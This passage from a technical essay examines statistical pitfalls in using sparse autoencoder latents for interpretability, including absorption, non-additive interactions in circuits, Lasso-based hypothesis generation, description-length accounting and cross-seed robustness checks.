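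Absorption causes the opposite error, in which a latent that belongs on the list doesn't fire on some of its cases. Suppose 25 of 100 reviews mention a dog, 5 of them a golden retriever, and the "dog" latent doesn't fire on those 5. If reviews that mention a dog average 4 stars and the others 3, comparing reviews where the latent fires with those where it doesn't gives a difference of 0.94 stars instead of 1. That is nearly right, but anyone who used the latent to study golden retrievers would find no cases.

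Latents can miss cases for other reasons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how a concept such as colour can be split among latents that each fire only when some unrelated context is also present. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent for "living room" that had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. They also removed latents that seemed unrelated to the concept from two probes that did poorly on altered text. The AUC rose by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than it had dropped, so missed cases were probably the larger problem for these probes.

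Rankings are an even less reliable guide to which latents to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by association hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider comparison supports the same conclusion. For each latent, they fitted a regression of the answer's log-probability on the latent's score and used the slope to predict the effect of an ablation. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the predicted direction was right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

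The regressions did worse than guessing, probably in part because they used only the last token and so couldn't predict any change for latents that fire only on earlier tokens. Omitted-variable bias explains another part of the gap. An ablation changes only the latent, but when a latent is stronger in one prompt than in another, other parts of the activation usually differ too, and the regression attributes their effects to the latent.

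### Hypothesis generation

Social scientists may want to know which properties of a text predict an outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on text embeddings and used a Lasso regression to pick 20 latents that predict the outcome. A language model then described each latent, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked" for headlines that attract more clicks. Lasso tends to keep only one of several nearly identical latents, which limits repetition, but the choice among them may be arbitrary.

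The final test replaces the latents with a language model's judgments of which held-out texts fit each description. One regression includes all 20 descriptions, so a description that merely repeats another is unlikely to be significant. Across three datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. In speeches from the US Congress, 28 of 33 significant hypotheses remained so after Movva and colleagues controlled for phrases already known to mark each party.

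A joint regression can still pick up a property that is only a proxy for a variable the regression leaves out. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) mention that talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states, not because parks are a partisan issue. They address this by comparing texts within groups, such as speeches on the same topic. They subtract each group's averages before running the Lasso and give small groups more weight.

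They tested this on summaries of bills with planted differences. When the relevant topics were rare, the average F1 score for recovering the differences was 0.23 with plain Lasso and 0.53 with the adjustment. Part of this gain comes from the adjusted method's extra information about which broad topics to look within. When a difference reversed direction between two periods, the adjustment did not help, but giving each latent a separate coefficient for each period raised the score from 0.36 to 0.58.

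On real data, experts gave an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5 to the hypotheses that only the adjusted method found, and 2.5 to those that only plain Lasso found. But each average covers just five hypotheses.

### Attribution and circuits

An attribution assigns each latent a share of the model's output, and a circuit connects the latents that affect that output. Both often start from the effect of removing one latent at a time. These effects sum to the effect of removing several latents together only if each latent's effect doesn't depend on which others are present. Independent firing and orthogonal directions don't guarantee this.

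Suppose two latents are active and a later neuron outputs 1. The neuron may need both latents, or either one may be enough.

| The neuron needs | Drop without latent 1 | Drop without latent 2 | Sum | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either latent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is twice the true effect in one case and misses it entirely in the other. The interaction between the latents is

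g(both) − g(1 only) − g(2 only) + g(neither)

where g is the neuron's output. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if the neuron needs both, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either is enough.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found both negative and positive interactions between units in a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of later computations. A unit for words starting with J had a negative interaction with a unit for "Jacob" (about −0.38), because the two provide overlapping evidence, and a positive interaction with a unit for given names (about 0.16). Ranking units by their individual effects would have discarded the J unit.

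Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, kept or removed random subsets of them, and recorded a score for the model's behaviour. They fitted an additive model to these scores, with one coefficient per latent, and calculated the share of the variance in scores it left unexplained on new subsets. For either neuron in the table, this share would be one third.

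The typical share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it was 0.02, and it rose to 0.12 when Ma and colleagues replaced the latents' contributions with random rotations that spanned the same space and had the same total. The latents did better than the rotations in all 18 comparisons, so they are at least better units for this purpose than arbitrary directions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.978 for the additive model and 0.996 with a term added for every pair. Additivity was a much worse approximation when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where the rank correlation was 0.59 without pair terms and 0.78 with them.

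Even when an additive model fits well, the effects of ablating latents one at a time may not sum to the effect of ablating them together. The fitted coefficients average each latent's effect over many subsets of latents, while an ordinary ablation removes one latent with all the others present. For the neuron that fires when either latent is active, the fit gives each latent a coefficient of 0.5, but ablating either one alone has no effect.

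The clearest measured case of this kind involves attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, some heads take over a task when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven main and backup heads one at a time, and the effects on the model's preference for the right answer added up to 0.67. Removing all eleven together had an effect of 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the effects were roughly additive. Adding individual effects can also overestimate the joint effect. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing both latents in a related pair, in a model of gene activity, typically had only 74% of the summed effect.

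Frequent co-firing is a poor guide to which latents interact. *PolySAE* (2026) trained an autoencoder whose decoder can multiply latents together, and the strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents fired together. These interactions help reconstruct one layer, so they may differ from interactions in later layers.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use Lasso to predict each latent from those in earlier layers, instead of running ablations. This takes much less compute, but they don't claim that a link's coefficient measures a causal effect. They aim to produce a sparse map of the strongest dependencies, which one could then test by intervening.

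### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder that describes activations in the fewest bits. They argue that people can understand latents only if the explanation of several together is the sum of their separate explanations, a property they call independent additivity. From this they conclude that a code's length in bits is the sum of the latents' separate entropies.

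That sum overstates the number of bits needed, by an amount equal to the total correlation. Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss such a case themselves, with "animal" as the parent feature and "bird" as the child. At the frequencies in the earlier absorption example, 25% and 5%, coding the two separately takes 1.098 bits. Coding "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 0.992 bits, so the separate code is about 11% too long. For the chain of 1,000 latents, it would be about 45% too long.

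So the meanings can add up even if the code lengths don't. A person can understand "bird" on its own even if the shortest code places it only after "animal".

The overestimate can also change which dictionary scores better. In the earlier composition example, with independent features, the sum of separate entropies was lower for one latent each for A and B than for the three latents "A only", "B only" and "both". Once the φ between the features exceeds about 0.3, the sum is lower for the three latents, although both dictionaries carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a reasonable rule for when to split features, but the three latents score better only because the code for the two latents ignores their correlation.

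For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, one estimate of the description length is 1,405 bits per token. This allows 14.6 bits to identify each active latent and 7 for its strength. The estimate is an upper bound. About 300 of the bits unnecessarily specify an order for the active latents, and removing them leaves about 1,100. Nobody knows how much accounting for dependence between latents would reduce this further.

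### Active latents as a set of concepts

Comparing two texts by how much their active latents overlap treats those latents as a list of the concepts present. This assumes that adding a concept adds its latents and leaves the others unchanged. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this assumption by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should remain active when "yellow" precedes it.

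In toy models with known features, wide enough autoencoders behaved this way. In language models, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off, and the share grew as the number of adjectives increased to five. If a noun has 50 active latents, loses 20 and gains 20 others, the Jaccard index between the two lists is only 0.43, although the object is the same. TopK autoencoders cannot pass this test because they fix the number of active latents, so every new one must replace another.

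Absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces the one for "shovel", doesn't seem to explain the lost latents. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but lost latents at broadly similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also think that interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable in earlier layers, so the model may already have finished using some of them.

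The counts may exaggerate the change because they weight a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Still, the overlap between lists recovered human categories such as "bird" no better than the cosine similarity of the original activations did. It was also almost unrelated to people's judgements of which birds are typical.

### Uses that need only useful latents

Peng and colleagues argue that much of the criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns tasks where the concept is known in advance, such as detecting basketball players or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Other methods often do better on these tasks. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, comparing the latents of models' responses showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than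 nine other models. The paper also reports that autoencoders found larger differences between sets of texts than language models did, at a half to an eighth of the cost.

This is a good reply for the discovery stage. If two latents on a list of suggestions overlap, the researcher wastes some time, and later tests can rule out a bystander latent. Movva and colleagues' procedure works this way, since its conclusions depend on the descriptions, not the latents. But if absorption hides the relevant cases and a hypothesis never makes the list, later tests cannot recover it. The reply also doesn't cover interpreting the coefficients, or ablating a latent because it ranked highly.

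### Checks

The easiest way to check a calculation that multiplies probabilities is to count how often the latents fire together. This requires a lot of text when the latents are rare. If two latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and are independent, they should fire together only about ten times in 10 million tokens. Before interpreting regression coefficients, an analyst can also predict each selected latent from the others and calculate its variance inflation factor.

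Repeating an analysis on shuffled data shows what it would find by chance. For joint counts, the random shifts described earlier can be used. For a ranking, one can shuffle the labels across documents and rank the latents again. With 200 documents and 16,384 unrelated latents, the top-ranked latent would have a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the label. Shuffling won't expose a bystander latent, because its correlation with the label is real. Detecting one requires comparing texts that are alike in the suspected cause, as Xu and colleagues do.

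To test whether attributions add up, an analyst can ablate latents one at a time and then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects. Ablating other latents with similar firing rates and strengths provides a control for whether the chosen ones matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine latents lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random groups left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the group matters, but testing whether its members act separately also requires ablating them one at a time.

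Training a second autoencoder with a different seed tests whether a result depends on one particular dictionary. Since many latents have no close match in another run, it is better to compare effects than directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for an image model, by ablating a latent in one autoencoder and its match in the other and calculating

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

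where δ and δ′ are the two effects and the sums run over a set of images. If the match has no effect at all, ε is 1. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which for effects of equal size means an angle of at most 29 degrees. If a latent fails, the next step is to try a combination of up to eight latents from the second autoencoder, since training may have split the same feature among several.
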